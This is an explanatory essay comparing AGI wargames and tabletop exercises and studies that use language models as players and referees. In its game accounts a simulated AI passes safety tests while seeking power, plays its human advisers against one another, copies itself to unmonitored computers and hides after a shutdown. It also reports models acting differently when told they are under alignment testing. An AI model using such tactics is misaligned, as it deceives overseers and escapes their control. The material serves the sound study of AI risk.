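The organisers have published little about how the AI's player takes secret actions. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project asks for someone to build a version with language models as the other characters. A prospective developer noted in a comment that AI 2027's summary has very little information about the mechanics. Players' accounts suggest that the AI can pass a company's safety tests while wanting power for itself, set the humans who ask its advice against one another, and leave copies of itself on unmonitored computers.

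Unlike the AI player, a Soviet team in a Cold War game had to imitate a government that existed, and a specialist could object if its behaviour was implausible. There are no such specialists on superintelligence. Setting the AI's goals by dice is a sensible way round this, because the organisers can vary them between games without pretending to predict them. The organisers still have to decide which goals are on the list and how likely each one is.

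Dice cannot make the player smarter, though. Adler's character became more capable each round, including at training even more powerful AIs, and Adler expected it to overtake him quickly. He thought his plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence could come up with. If the AI loses, then, it might only be because its player missed something. The facilitator can compensate by letting a mediocre plan succeed, but then the outcome depends on the facilitator's view of superintelligence. Somebody discussing a similar game suggested having a large online audience play the AI together, since a crowd could do more work per turn than the human teams.

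The AI also works for other players, whereas the Soviet team in the Cold War games sat in its own room and everyone knew it was the opponent. One copy of the AI works for the company, and after the weights are stolen another works for China. Later in the game, nearly every leader may depend on AI advisers. A country team can deceive its rivals about its own plans, but the AI can also mislead players about anything they ask it to look into.

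Unlike a government in these games, which has its own territory and forces, the AI depends, at least at first, on computers that belong to somebody else, so its owners can change its instructions or switch it off. But it becomes more capable every round just because time has passed, so it usually has a stronger reason to be patient than a country team does.

The AI's player may have to represent many systems whose instructions conflict, while a country team represents one government. The AI's player also has to decide what kind of thing the AI is, while someone playing a government can draw on how a real office behaves. In a proposed "AI Takeover RPG", all the players would instead play the AI, or a society of AIs on one server, and the game master would play the company that built it, its scientists and the politicians. There would be more people planning the AI's moves, but one person would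 have to invent all the human responses that players supply in the AI Futures exercise.

### A good ending from a lucky roll

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, played in one of two games at a conference in November 2024 and described it in *AI #92*. His account outlines the game but does not divide the events into numbered turns.

Mowshowitz started as Altman, on the assumption that Altman would by then fully control OpenAI. Jan Kulveit played the AIs, whose values came from an early roll. When the United States combined its AI efforts into one project, Altman and Elon Musk fought for control of it. Musk won on a die roll, so Mowshowitz was "suddenly" playing Musk.

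He gave alignment little attention because he thought his character would have done the same. He did give the alignment team roughly what it insisted on, and at one point the company tried to bring its concerns to the president, but the president's player was busy with geopolitics and never responded. A player representing NATO and America's allies kept joking about how irrelevant those countries had made themselves.

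The human players increasingly handed decisions to the AIs. Mowshowitz agreed with Kulveit that the AIs would only have to seem helpful and aligned for this to happen, without manipulating anyone, because any actor that refused to delegate would lose to one that did. Towards the end the players arranged a pause, but it was not strict enough to work.

The game still ended well, because the roll had given the AIs values close to what humanity would want if it fully understood the consequences. Mowshowitz thought misaligned AIs were far more likely in such a situation, and that the same game would have ended badly with them. The AIs would presumably also have prevented a stricter pause.

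The happy ending therefore depended more on a die roll than on the players. The players' delegation to the AIs is more informative, because the AIs didn't trick them into it and the reason for it would apply to real competitors. Even so, the players had a few hours and no staff, and the organisers had decided that AI would soon be better than people at their jobs. Players with more time might have looked for ways to use AI without trusting it completely.

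Mowshowitz also found that the results depended on when certain abilities appear, especially superhuman persuasion. At the same conference he met people who believe that the best human persuaders are already near the limit. If one of them had facilitated, the AI would have had to find another way to win. A person playing the AI cannot demonstrate superhuman persuasion at the table, so somebody has to rule that it has worked.

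### Two games about a pause

The project has also run a game in which the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be. The scenario was close to the project's policy proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a pathway to delaying superintelligence. The government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

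In a second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The companies, Europe and the AI safety community behaved roughly as the organisers expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

The American team in the RAND social scientists' game was also allowed to depart from what its real government would do. In both games, this rule lets players test a policy without making the rest of the world more favourable to it.

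China lacked leverage. If the United States doesn't get the pause it proposes, it can carry on, probably win the race and accept some risk that AI takes over. China would therefore agree to almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the Plan A game it made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. A Chinese proposal carries much less weight because the United States has more computing power and influence. China could do better on safety and put all its resources into catching up, but it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk.

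There was also a power struggle inside an American AI company. The AIs wanted power but had some ethical limits, and one of their goals was to follow their "spec", the document describing how a model should behave. The players used OpenAI's real Model Spec as a reference. Under the spec, the AIs' first priority was to uphold principles such as human rights, and their second was to obey the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever operates the model. It therefore mattered during the power struggle who physically controlled the computers and was writing those instructions. Copies with different instructions often came into conflict.

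The company's safety tests missed the AIs' desire for power because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs would have avoided anyway. The AIs gained influence by giving advice. Once the AIs were capable enough, every important actor needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used each quarrel between humans to get closer to their goals. Humans under AI influence could rewrite the spec to match the AI's values, which would turn a system that had obeyed its rules into a dangerous one.

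At one point in the game, missiles with conventional warheads destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, then became more important because a month of its production was a larger share of the computing power that remained. This reasoning holds even if the rest of the game is unrealistic.

The contrast between the two games is suggestive, but they differed in more than which government wanted the pause. Each was a separate session with its own draw for the AI's goals. The argument about leverage is stronger than the results because readers can check it without trusting the game.

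Kokotajlo, who took part, thought China could have been bolder, particularly by pushing early for a deal, and wanted to replay the game to see if a more aggressive China could win. But the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, so the Chinese side had little time to act. Its players may also have been poorly placed to judge what Beijing would risk, since the past participants listed by the AI Futures Project are AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists, who would not necessarily know the Chinese government well.

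One player was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises. Another critic complained that the game had too few AIs, expecting thousands or millions of systems with separate goals because operators give copies of the same model different instructions. Someone involved replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. One company's AIs made up about 20 per cent of all AIs at first and a little over half at one point, and the five largest factions controlled something like 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. So the game could reasonably represent one to four AI factions and treat the rest as minor troublemakers. This simplification is fair if the AIs in each data centre share a goal, but the conflicts between copies in the same game give some reason to doubt that they do.

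### Losing after the shutdown

A session in Washington tested the common hope that an obvious warning would let people stop a rogue AI. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials, got that warning when the AI openly went rogue, and they responded by unplugging the servers in every country. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, written by a participant, reports that this took a few months, and that by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

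Unlike RAND's Robot Insurgency players, who never worked out how to shut their machines down, the players in Washington succeeded but still thought they had lost. In their closing discussion, they largely agreed that the hidden superintelligence would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps through hacking or by manipulating people. They had also switched off any other AIs that might have been able to fight it.

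The delay is the most useful part of this story, since it gives planners something specific to shorten. The defeat is weaker evidence, because nobody played the months in which the AI would have had to rebuild its power from a few computers while the world searched for it. The players inferred the outcome from their beliefs about superintelligence, and sceptical players could have decided from the same position that the humans had won.

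### What other groups changed

The exercise is easy to reuse, and local organisers have altered it freely. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival, the host in Munich, advertised ten-minute turns that each covered one month. Players could be Altman, Xi Jinping or the *New York Times*. Parzival split the AI into at least two roles, "o5" (named like an OpenAI model) and a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem". This lets the AIs bargain with each other, but ten minutes is very little time to negotiate a treaty and make a secret plan.

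Two larger games made more substantial changes.

| | Standard AI Futures game | AGI and animals | The Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 8–14 | 19 | about 40 |
| Rounds | about 30 minutes each | four | three |
| Total time | four hours | three hours | about an hour and a half |
| The AI | usually one player | not among the listed roles | a team of three |

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all beings that can feel, wanted to know whether the animal movement's strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. It first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then ran it with a new scenario about animals, and revised it again for 19 leaders of the movement who met in Warsaw in September 2025. The players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media.

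The game began in January 2029. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the United States banned by executive order cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. The European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken, and China offered a cage-free version to enter the market. Campaigners in Africa had little success against a cheap and reliable supply of protein.

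After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. Vegan employees at one AI company had been on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike briefly worked. With AGI available, the company no longer needed the strikers, and the American government ordered it to fire them. An agreement to pause AI soon collapsed, and by the final round China was storing food for a war with the United States.

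In this version, AGI is an event that changes the other players' positions, much like an inject in a Day After exercise. This leaves room for about ten kinds of actor and a different subject, but it also means the AI cannot have a view about animals. Campaigners can still learn from the game. From the strike, for example, they can see that their influence over AI companies may be temporary, and that reasoning holds even if every other event in the game is wrong.

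Both animal-themed games ended with American and Chinese escalation that pushed animals aside, which participants found striking. This happened perhaps partly because the games were adapted from an exercise that already centres on a race between those two countries. Sentient Futures said that next time it would make players devote more of their actions to animals. It acknowledged that it had simplified many things to keep the game moving, and that the results were only as good as the players' understanding of their characters.

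D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame, previewed in Berkeley in 2026, used teams to handle the number of players. About 40 people played in teams of about three. The teams included OpenAI, Anthropic, the governments of the United States and China, "Capital", "The Public" and "The AI". Phoenix had dropped the European Union because its players had little to do. Over three rounds the teams made deals and declared their actions, and the game master decided what happened.

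To make the game quick to teach, Phoenix left out resources and limits on action. A company could simply announce a new model, and China could launch a cyberattack. A game designer who played in the preview found this confusing, because players could not tell how much they could do in a turn or what the game master would allow. Some were also unsure whether "The AI" was a superintelligence with its own goals or a group of humans misusing powerful models. The Public spent two rounds worrying and then attempted a coup against the American government, but the game never resolved the attempt.

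The Endgame's designer wanted to add computing power, talent, money and other resources, and to keep the AI's abilities secret while they grew. These changes would make the game more like Intelligence Rising, with its scores and technology levels, and it would take longer to teach. One participant, who had also played the AI Futures exercise in a session of more than six hours, thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason to ask how much the extra rounds add to a longer game's value.

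### Resemblance to RAND, without a documented link

There is no documentation that the AI Futures exercise descends from RAND's Cold War game or its Day After exercises. The AI Futures Project's page mentions RAND in connection with a fellowship it recommends and a forecasting leaderboard on which Eli Lifland, one of the project's researchers, ranks first. It also thanks Matt Chessen, presumably the Chessen who co-wrote RAND's reports on Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift, for feedback on the AI 2027 scenario. That would be a personal connection to RAND's AGI exercises, but it isn't evidence of where the game came from.

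The exercise still resembles the Cold War games. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) puts most tabletop exercises in the same "qualitative" class as the games that grew out of RAND's Social Science Division, because players in both can describe any action that would be possible in real life and a moderator decides the result. That classification is based on how games work, and two groups could arrive at the same mechanics separately. The facilitator's name, "Reality", also has a precedent in the "Nature" group of Goldhamer's 1954 design, but it is an obvious enough name for a referee that the organisers could easily have thought of it themselves.

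The animal version's descent from the AI Futures exercise is documented. Sentient Futures states that it ran the original exercise before adapting it and had early guidance from the AI Futures Project.

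## Language models as players and organisers

In the AI Futures exercise, a person plays an AI. Researchers have also tried the reverse, using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players and organisers. The main attraction is the time this could save. By Jones's figures, players in a Cold War game spent about half their time waiting for the control group to write the next situation.

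### RAND's automated game

RAND's Strategy Assessment Center had already automated the whole game in the 1980s, replacing both the control group and the playing teams with models. Other organisers who went beyond computer models of combat kept the teams but limited them to moves that a computer could process, which in Jones's view was no longer free-form gaming. RAND's models always gave the same result from the same assumptions, so an analyst could change one assumption, run the game again and know what had caused any difference. This isn't possible with human players, because even the same people learn from one game to the next.

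Jones called the efficiency gain from RAND's automated system enormous, but thought the system had two drawbacks. It could handle only the kinds of conflict its builders had modelled, and nobody went through the crisis themselves. People who play a free-form game form their own view of the problem and of how closely the game resembled real life. An analyst with results from many automated runs has to convince an audience without that experience.

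The automated players were also slow to build. They were expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* quotes a 1984 progress report whose writers expected to spend most of that year turning prose descriptions into fewer than half a dozen models of escalation. A language model can work directly from the prose, without a list of permitted moves. But its answers usually vary from run to run, so an analyst needs many runs to see the effect of changing an assumption.

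Organisers can now give a model almost any job in the old format.

| Job | What organisers hope to gain |
|---|---|
| Playing a team | They need fewer experts and can run the same crisis many times |
| Advising a team | Players get some of the staff work that a real government has |
| Acting for absent countries | The control group no longer has to play foreign governments while judging the results |
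| Writing injects | New events can follow from what the players did |
| Adjudicating | Players wait minutes instead of hours, and researchers can repeat a ruling to see if it changes |

### From scenario to ruling in Snow Globe

Snow Globe can do all of these jobs, and a person can take over any role through a web page. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for American intelligence agencies, built it and released the code in 2024. Its designers cite Goldhamer and Speier's 1959 paper, the materials for the 1993 Day After exercises and a history of RAND's two Cold War Games. They also use the word "nature" for events that no player ordered, a term they took from the social scientists' game. No such influence is documented for the AI Futures exercise or Intelligence Rising.

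*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* works through a crisis between two invented countries with nuclear weapons. Tyriana, a province of Azuristan, declares independence and asks neighbouring Crimsonia to defend it. Most people in Tyriana belong to Crimsonia's main ethnic group.

The program sends each player the record of the game so far, a short description of the leader it is playing, and a question about what it will do. Neither player sees the other's answer. In the example, both leaders have instructions to avoid war at all costs. Azuristan's president opens talks, offers Tyriana economic incentives and sends more troops to the border. Crimsonia's premier supports Tyriana, proposes mediation and keeps the army ready but restrained.

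The control model then receives both plans and a prompt to combine them into a story of the next month. The designers found that adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce surprises that seemed natural. In this case, several Tyrianan leaders defect to Azuristan, other countries threaten sanctions, and ethnic tension rises elsewhere. The story goes into the record and becomes the situation for the next move.

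This is thin adjudication. The story mostly repeats the two plans and does not settle whether Tyriana accepted the incentives or how Crimsonia reacted to the troops. A Cold War control group would have had to decide both, because the next move depends on them. Snow Globe's designers often used a model small enough to run on a gaming laptop, and a current model would probably write a better ruling. Snow Globe can also imitate the separate papers of a Cold War game by giving each player its own incomplete record.

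The designers report that poor rulings usually either repeat earlier text or invent plans that the players never made. Inventing plans breaks one of Jones's main rules, that the control group may not move a team's forces for it. The designers still want a model that sometimes makes things up, because someone has to invent the events that nobody planned. A referee needs to invent events such as the weather without inventing orders for the players, but so far the same tendency produces both.

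They also tested whether a leader's description affects the outcome by running the crisis 20 times with each of three pairings of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four runs with a dovish Azuristan and a hawkish Crimsonia, and 14 runs with two hawks. The designers warn against taking the exact frequencies seriously. The hawks' instructions were to pursue their goals even if this meant starting a war, so the test mainly shows that the model follows its instructions.

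In April 2025, In-Q-Tel and the CIA used Snow Globe to provide human players with AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the game, in which six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis. Each player chose from six assistant characters, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician, and used them to look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations. These players could choose their assistants' biases, whereas Jones's advisory subteams developed the biases of the agencies they represented.

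Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. There were six players, and three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so probably only four answered. All who did agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". But only one player, who had the most experience of writing prompts, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning, so the others may not have been in a good position to judge this.

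### How steady is a model as referee?

The previous exercises depend heavily on one facilitator's judgment, so the same moves might not get the same rulings twice. Epstein (2026) tested this in *Thumb on the scale*, using language models as referees. The exercise concerned a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The roles included the laboratory, investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents.

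The players followed a fixed script, which included odds of success for each of 378 actions. The referee converted the odds into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls the same throughout, so an outcome could change only if the referee's ruling changed.

The referee's freedom to set target numbers seems to have affected the consistency of outcomes more than the choice of model did. When the referee started from a target number in a rulebook and could adjust it, a second run changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes. When it set the target without a rulebook number, a second run changed 14 to 16 per cent. Each point on the die is worth 5 per cent, so an average shift of about three points in the target would account for the higher rate. Replacing one company's model with another's added only about three percentage points, and nine games are too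 few to confirm that difference.

Totals can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four models disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because most differences cancelled out. One of the exercise's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often it appeared.

Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, and a bad rulebook can still be consistent. The scripted players also could not react to a changed ruling, as live players would. In a live game, a few different rulings early on could therefore lead to a different crisis.

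Contrary Research offers a game in which five human teams compete in a world inspired by AI 2027, and an AI game master decides the results of all their moves. If the model's rulings are unconstrained, the same moves might get a different result on another run, so luck probably remains in a form that players cannot see, even though Contrary Research's website advertises "no dice" and "no luck".

The AI Futures Project wants an online version of its wargame in which language models would play the other characters and no facilitator would be needed. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes this idea but does not present a working game. The project hopes that millions of people will eventually take part, and it expects the best online version to look and feel very different from the in-person one.

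In such a game, a person would still go through the crisis, an experience Jones thought RAND's automated game had lost, but there would be no other human players. One commenter urged the project to allow any mix of humans and models from the start, because this would be hard to add later. *Rehearsing the Future*, which introduces a single-player prototype, raises the concern that a lone player may miss the group dynamics that make these exercises useful. It also questions whether AI should do the scoring, and suggests combining the digital version with in-person exercises.

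### Models playing governments

Language models behaved aggressively in early experiments. In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 preset actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models they tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

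Newer models do not reliably choose as people do either. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and menus as business students who had played four crisis simulations. The models made the same choices as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The menus had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and the models did little or no better than that in the second round. The students were not experts, and another group of students might also have disagreed with them, so this is not evidence that the models chose badly.

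Menus also remove the old format's requirement that players come up with their own moves. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a more open game, which the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with a naval escort. The model weighed Russian priorities and institutions according to a prompt and produced one national decision per turn.

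Jones worried that the control group in a single-team game has to play one side and judge both. It no longer has to when a model plays the opponent. In this game the model was an effective opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage of the boarding. The NATO players split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

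The model was less convincing as Russia. Specialists who reviewed the game found its play too logical. It never made a direct nuclear threat or approached another leader privately, and its plans met none of the delays, corruption and poor communication that hamper real Russian operations. It also justified a restricted zone by citing a maritime safety treaty that does not provide for one, an error the Latvian attaché noticed during play. So replacing a person with a model does not remove the trouble that RAND's Soviet teams had in the 1960s.

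Payne ran the most detailed of these experiments, with models on both sides. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two invented nuclear powers based loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and a random accident sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

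At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Claude often threatened a strategic nuclear attack but never launched one. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games against the other models and lost all four, but won six of eight when there was a deadline. It twice ended up in all-out nuclear war because an accident had escalated a lesser nuclear action. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

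The rules partly explain the violence, because whichever side acts more aggressively in a turn gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Conceding therefore loses territory, and a player facing defeat at a deadline has little reason to hold back. The game has fixed actions and calculates results by formula, which makes it closer to the RAND mathematicians' Cold War Game than to the social scientists' version. Players of the mathematicians' game also resorted to nuclear weapons. The differences between the models are more informative than the violence itself, because all three played under the same rules. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain GPT-5.2's change.

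### The actor or only the model?

Payne anticipates the objection that the Cold War details led the models to imitate Cold War behaviour, and replies that a recognisable setting lets them use what they know about strategy, that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently when given the same material. This is a good answer to that objection. But if changing the model changes how the government behaves, the game is evidence about models. Payne accepts much of this, and says simulations will be useful for studying strategy only once researchers have established where models do and do not reason like people.

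A language model's own tendencies are what matter to anyone considering it as an adviser in a crisis. A game played by the model may be decent evidence of those tendencies even if it is weak evidence of how Moscow would act.

Wolfe blames the excessive calm of the simulated Russia partly on the prompt, which penalised escalation and described institutions but not Vladimir Putin's temperament. Wolfe also suspects the model's training on text that favours rational, consensus answers, and proposes adding a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation that lead to sudden risk-taking. This might make the model a better opponent in training exercises. But the volatility would come from whoever wrote the profile, so seeing it in play would not be evidence that Russia behaves that way.

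Instructions can also affect a model in ways that organisers do not intend. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, gave 20 models forecasts that varied in the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Adding one sentence, which told the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, made every model less willing and lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7. The chance of success had been the biggest influence on 17 of the models, but with the extra sentence civilian deaths were the biggest influence on 12.

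Calling the task a game can make language models more willing to take part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The same model could therefore play a peaceful government, play a warlike one or refuse to play, depending on how the organiser's prompt describes the exercise.

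A model playing a future AI, like a person in that role, cannot show what a much more capable system would think of. The model is at least an AI itself, and it may be a predecessor of the system it portrays. Payne found that the three companies' models had much the same dispositions as their predecessors in an earlier tournament of simpler games, so some tendencies may carry over between generations. However, the model's performance may draw on stories about rogue AI or on its training to appear safe, and the warning about being tested is especially relevant when the game is about whether an AI can be trusted.

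Organisers could give several models the same secret goals and position in the AI Futures exercise, with and without mentioning a test. A tactic that all the models found would be worth defending against, whatever a future AI turns out to want. Organisers would learn much less from the models' willingness to use it, because they would have supplied the goals themselves.

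## What the format represents poorly, and how the designs compare

The AI exercises have each changed some parts of the Cold War game and kept others.

| Exercise | Who has a team | How capability changes | Who plays the AI | What is secret | Who adjudicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War crisis game | Usually two governments | A fact book fixes the forces at the start | There is no AI | Each side's plans, except from the control group | A control group, over several hours |
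| RAND's Day After AGI | One group, usually the US government | The scenario writers set it before play | Nobody; it appears in briefings | What the second briefing will say | Nobody; RAND writes the second briefing in advance |
| Intelligence Rising | Two governments and two companies | Teams research a technology tree and roll dice | Nobody; the teams build it | Research and some policy actions, if a team chooses | One facilitator, with dice |
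| AI Futures exercise | Governments, a company, the public and the AI, mostly one player each | It follows the AI 2027 forecast | Usually one participant | The AI's goals and the players' private plans | One facilitator, with dice |
| Snow Globe | Any mix of people and language models | The scenario or the referee decides | Models usually play human leaders | Each side's move, until both have chosen | A language model or a person |

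No design lets players control everything. Teams in Intelligence Rising influence how fast AI advances, but no one plays the AI. The AI Futures exercise has someone play the AI and uses a forecast to set the pace of its progress. Each feature that players control gives the adjudicator more to rule on, and one facilitator can't rule on all of them in half an hour. Designers therefore have to simplify something, and a simplification that suits one question can make the exercise a poor way to study another.

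### Capability that grows between moves

A Cold War game stops its clock while the teams deliberate and uses the same fact book throughout. This works because armed forces change slowly. An army that grows by 10 per cent a year grows by less than 1 per cent in thirty days, the length of the time jump before the last move of POLEX II. The control group therefore mostly has to subtract combat losses. Teams can write orders for the coming days because they know what forces they will have.

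AI may change much faster. If capability doubles every *T* months, a jump of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(L/T). A game with four six-month jumps covers two years. With a doubling time of four months, capability doubles six times over that period and ends up 64 times as high. A one-week jump raises it by only about 4 per cent.

Four months is close to a measured doubling time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then calculates how long a task each model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50 per cent. In METR's original data, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, based on METR's fit as of October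 2026.

| Jump in game time | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 4% |
| Thirty days | 10% | 17% |
| Six months | 1.8-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Two years | 11-fold | 51-fold |

These figures are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the newer doubling time runs from 104 to 158 days, so growth over two years could be anywhere from 25-fold to 130-fold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Several newer models have no published time horizon. Growth could also slow, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted it would in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

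A country's power doesn't grow 51-fold when its AI models can handle tasks 51 times as long, and navies and chip factories take longer than four months to double. Most of a fact book would therefore still be usable after two years, but the control group would have to rewrite its pages on AI between moves. That could be difficult, since the background papers for POLEX II took five weeks. Teams would also struggle to write contingent orders for systems that nobody had seen yet.

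Waiting is also riskier in an AGI exercise. A Cold War team can often spend a move gathering information and still have much the same options afterwards, but a team that spends six months working out how to control one AI model may then have to control a much stronger one.

RAND avoids most of this by keeping its crises short. Only a week passes between the two turns of Robot Insurgency, so a fixed level of AI is a good approximation. But RAND generally sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months after the day of play. If the time horizon doubled every 129 days, it would grow seven- to nineteen-fold before the crisis began. The scenario writers decide how that growth has changed the world, and the players have no influence over it. According to Smith and colleagues, RAND's scenarios cover several levels of AI progress, but no group plays through the change from one level to the next.

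The technology tree in Intelligence Rising lets players influence growth, but only along paths its designers foresaw. Gruetzemacher and colleagues added separate rules for computing power only after a participant asked for them.

The two-year turns in Intelligence Rising are also too long to represent short delays well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is at most an eighth of a turn, so the game could hardly show whether the wait had helped. In Robot Insurgency, the wait would outlast the crisis. The AI Futures exercise has turns of one to three months, so its facilitator could represent the wait by holding back the AI's next advance for a turn.

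Following a forecast, as the AI Futures exercise does, also leaves the facilitator less to decide. But anyone who rejects the forecast can dismiss the decisions players based on it. Organisers could partly address this by running the same game at both of METR's rates. If players make the same decisions after 11-fold and 51-fold growth, people who disagree about the forecast can still use the result.

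Designers could also vary secrecy. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes two views of what makes a race to AGI dangerous. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a fast and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. A designer could test the two ideas separately by running four versions of one game, combining fast or slow growth with open or hidden research. This would show whether players became more aggressive when they were hurried or when they were uninformed, though it wouldn't prove either of them right about real governments. An ordinary Cold War fact book is a poor starting point for this experiment because it tells each team what its opponent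 has.

### Firms inside a country

A team in a Cold War game speaks for a whole government, and the control group must carry out its orders. If the fact book lists American AI companies among the American team's assets, the team can halt training by writing "stop training the new model", and nobody in the game has a reason to refuse or ask for something in return.

The control group could rule that a company complies slowly. Jones tolerated badly executed orders if they served the purpose of the game. But the organisers would be inventing the company's objections and what it would take to overcome them, so the players would be learning the organisers' view of companies.

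Intelligence Rising shows how a separate company team lets a game represent bargaining between a company and its government. The American government often asked an American company to develop autonomous weapons, which started arguments within the company's team, and the team sometimes refused. In quite a few games the company agreed in exchange for resources or favourable policy, and it often did the work in secret. A single American team could have settled this in one sentence of its move. The specific bargains are weak evidence about real companies, because players made them up under the game's rules.

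Games with company teams still have blind spots. People playing a company tend to imagine the kind they already know, and players often objected to a future in which one company became rich enough to dominate everybody else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the objection might reflect a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination, and pointed to the East India Company's power in the eighteenth century as a precedent for such dominance.

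Teams in the free-form format don't have to be states. Jones mentions games about lawsuits and games among industries, environmentalists and regulators. In Cold War games, teams represented governments because governments owned the weapons. Private companies own the most advanced AI, so an AGI exercise that copies the old list of teams assigns the most important assets to the wrong teams.

A December 2026 announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI is a useful test of this. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The Americans briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber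 agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

Each company had to decide whether to tell the government, how much to tell it, and whether to make a joint announcement with a competitor. The government had to decide which allies to inform. A game with only an American and a Chinese team leaves out the companies' decisions. The American team reads in its papers that American AI has found a weakness, then decides what to do about it.

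The event would make a very good first briefing in RAND's format, because the players would start where the government started, with news from companies that knew more than it did. They could discuss which allies to tell and how quickly to replace the vulnerable systems. But they couldn't ask a company what else it had found and watch it decide how to answer.

Intelligence Rising includes the companies, the secret research and, in its technology tree, automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Its scores fit the event less well because cyber capabilities normally make their owner stronger, whereas a flaw in cryptography that everyone uses also exposes the country that finds it. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves brought forward their move to newer standards. A facilitator could raise the finder's cyber power and lower global stability, but would have to think of this during the game.

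The standard AI Futures exercise could represent the talks between a company and the government, but it has only one leading American company. That company would not have to worry that a competitor had found the same weakness and might announce it first. Adding a player for the competitor would fix this easily.

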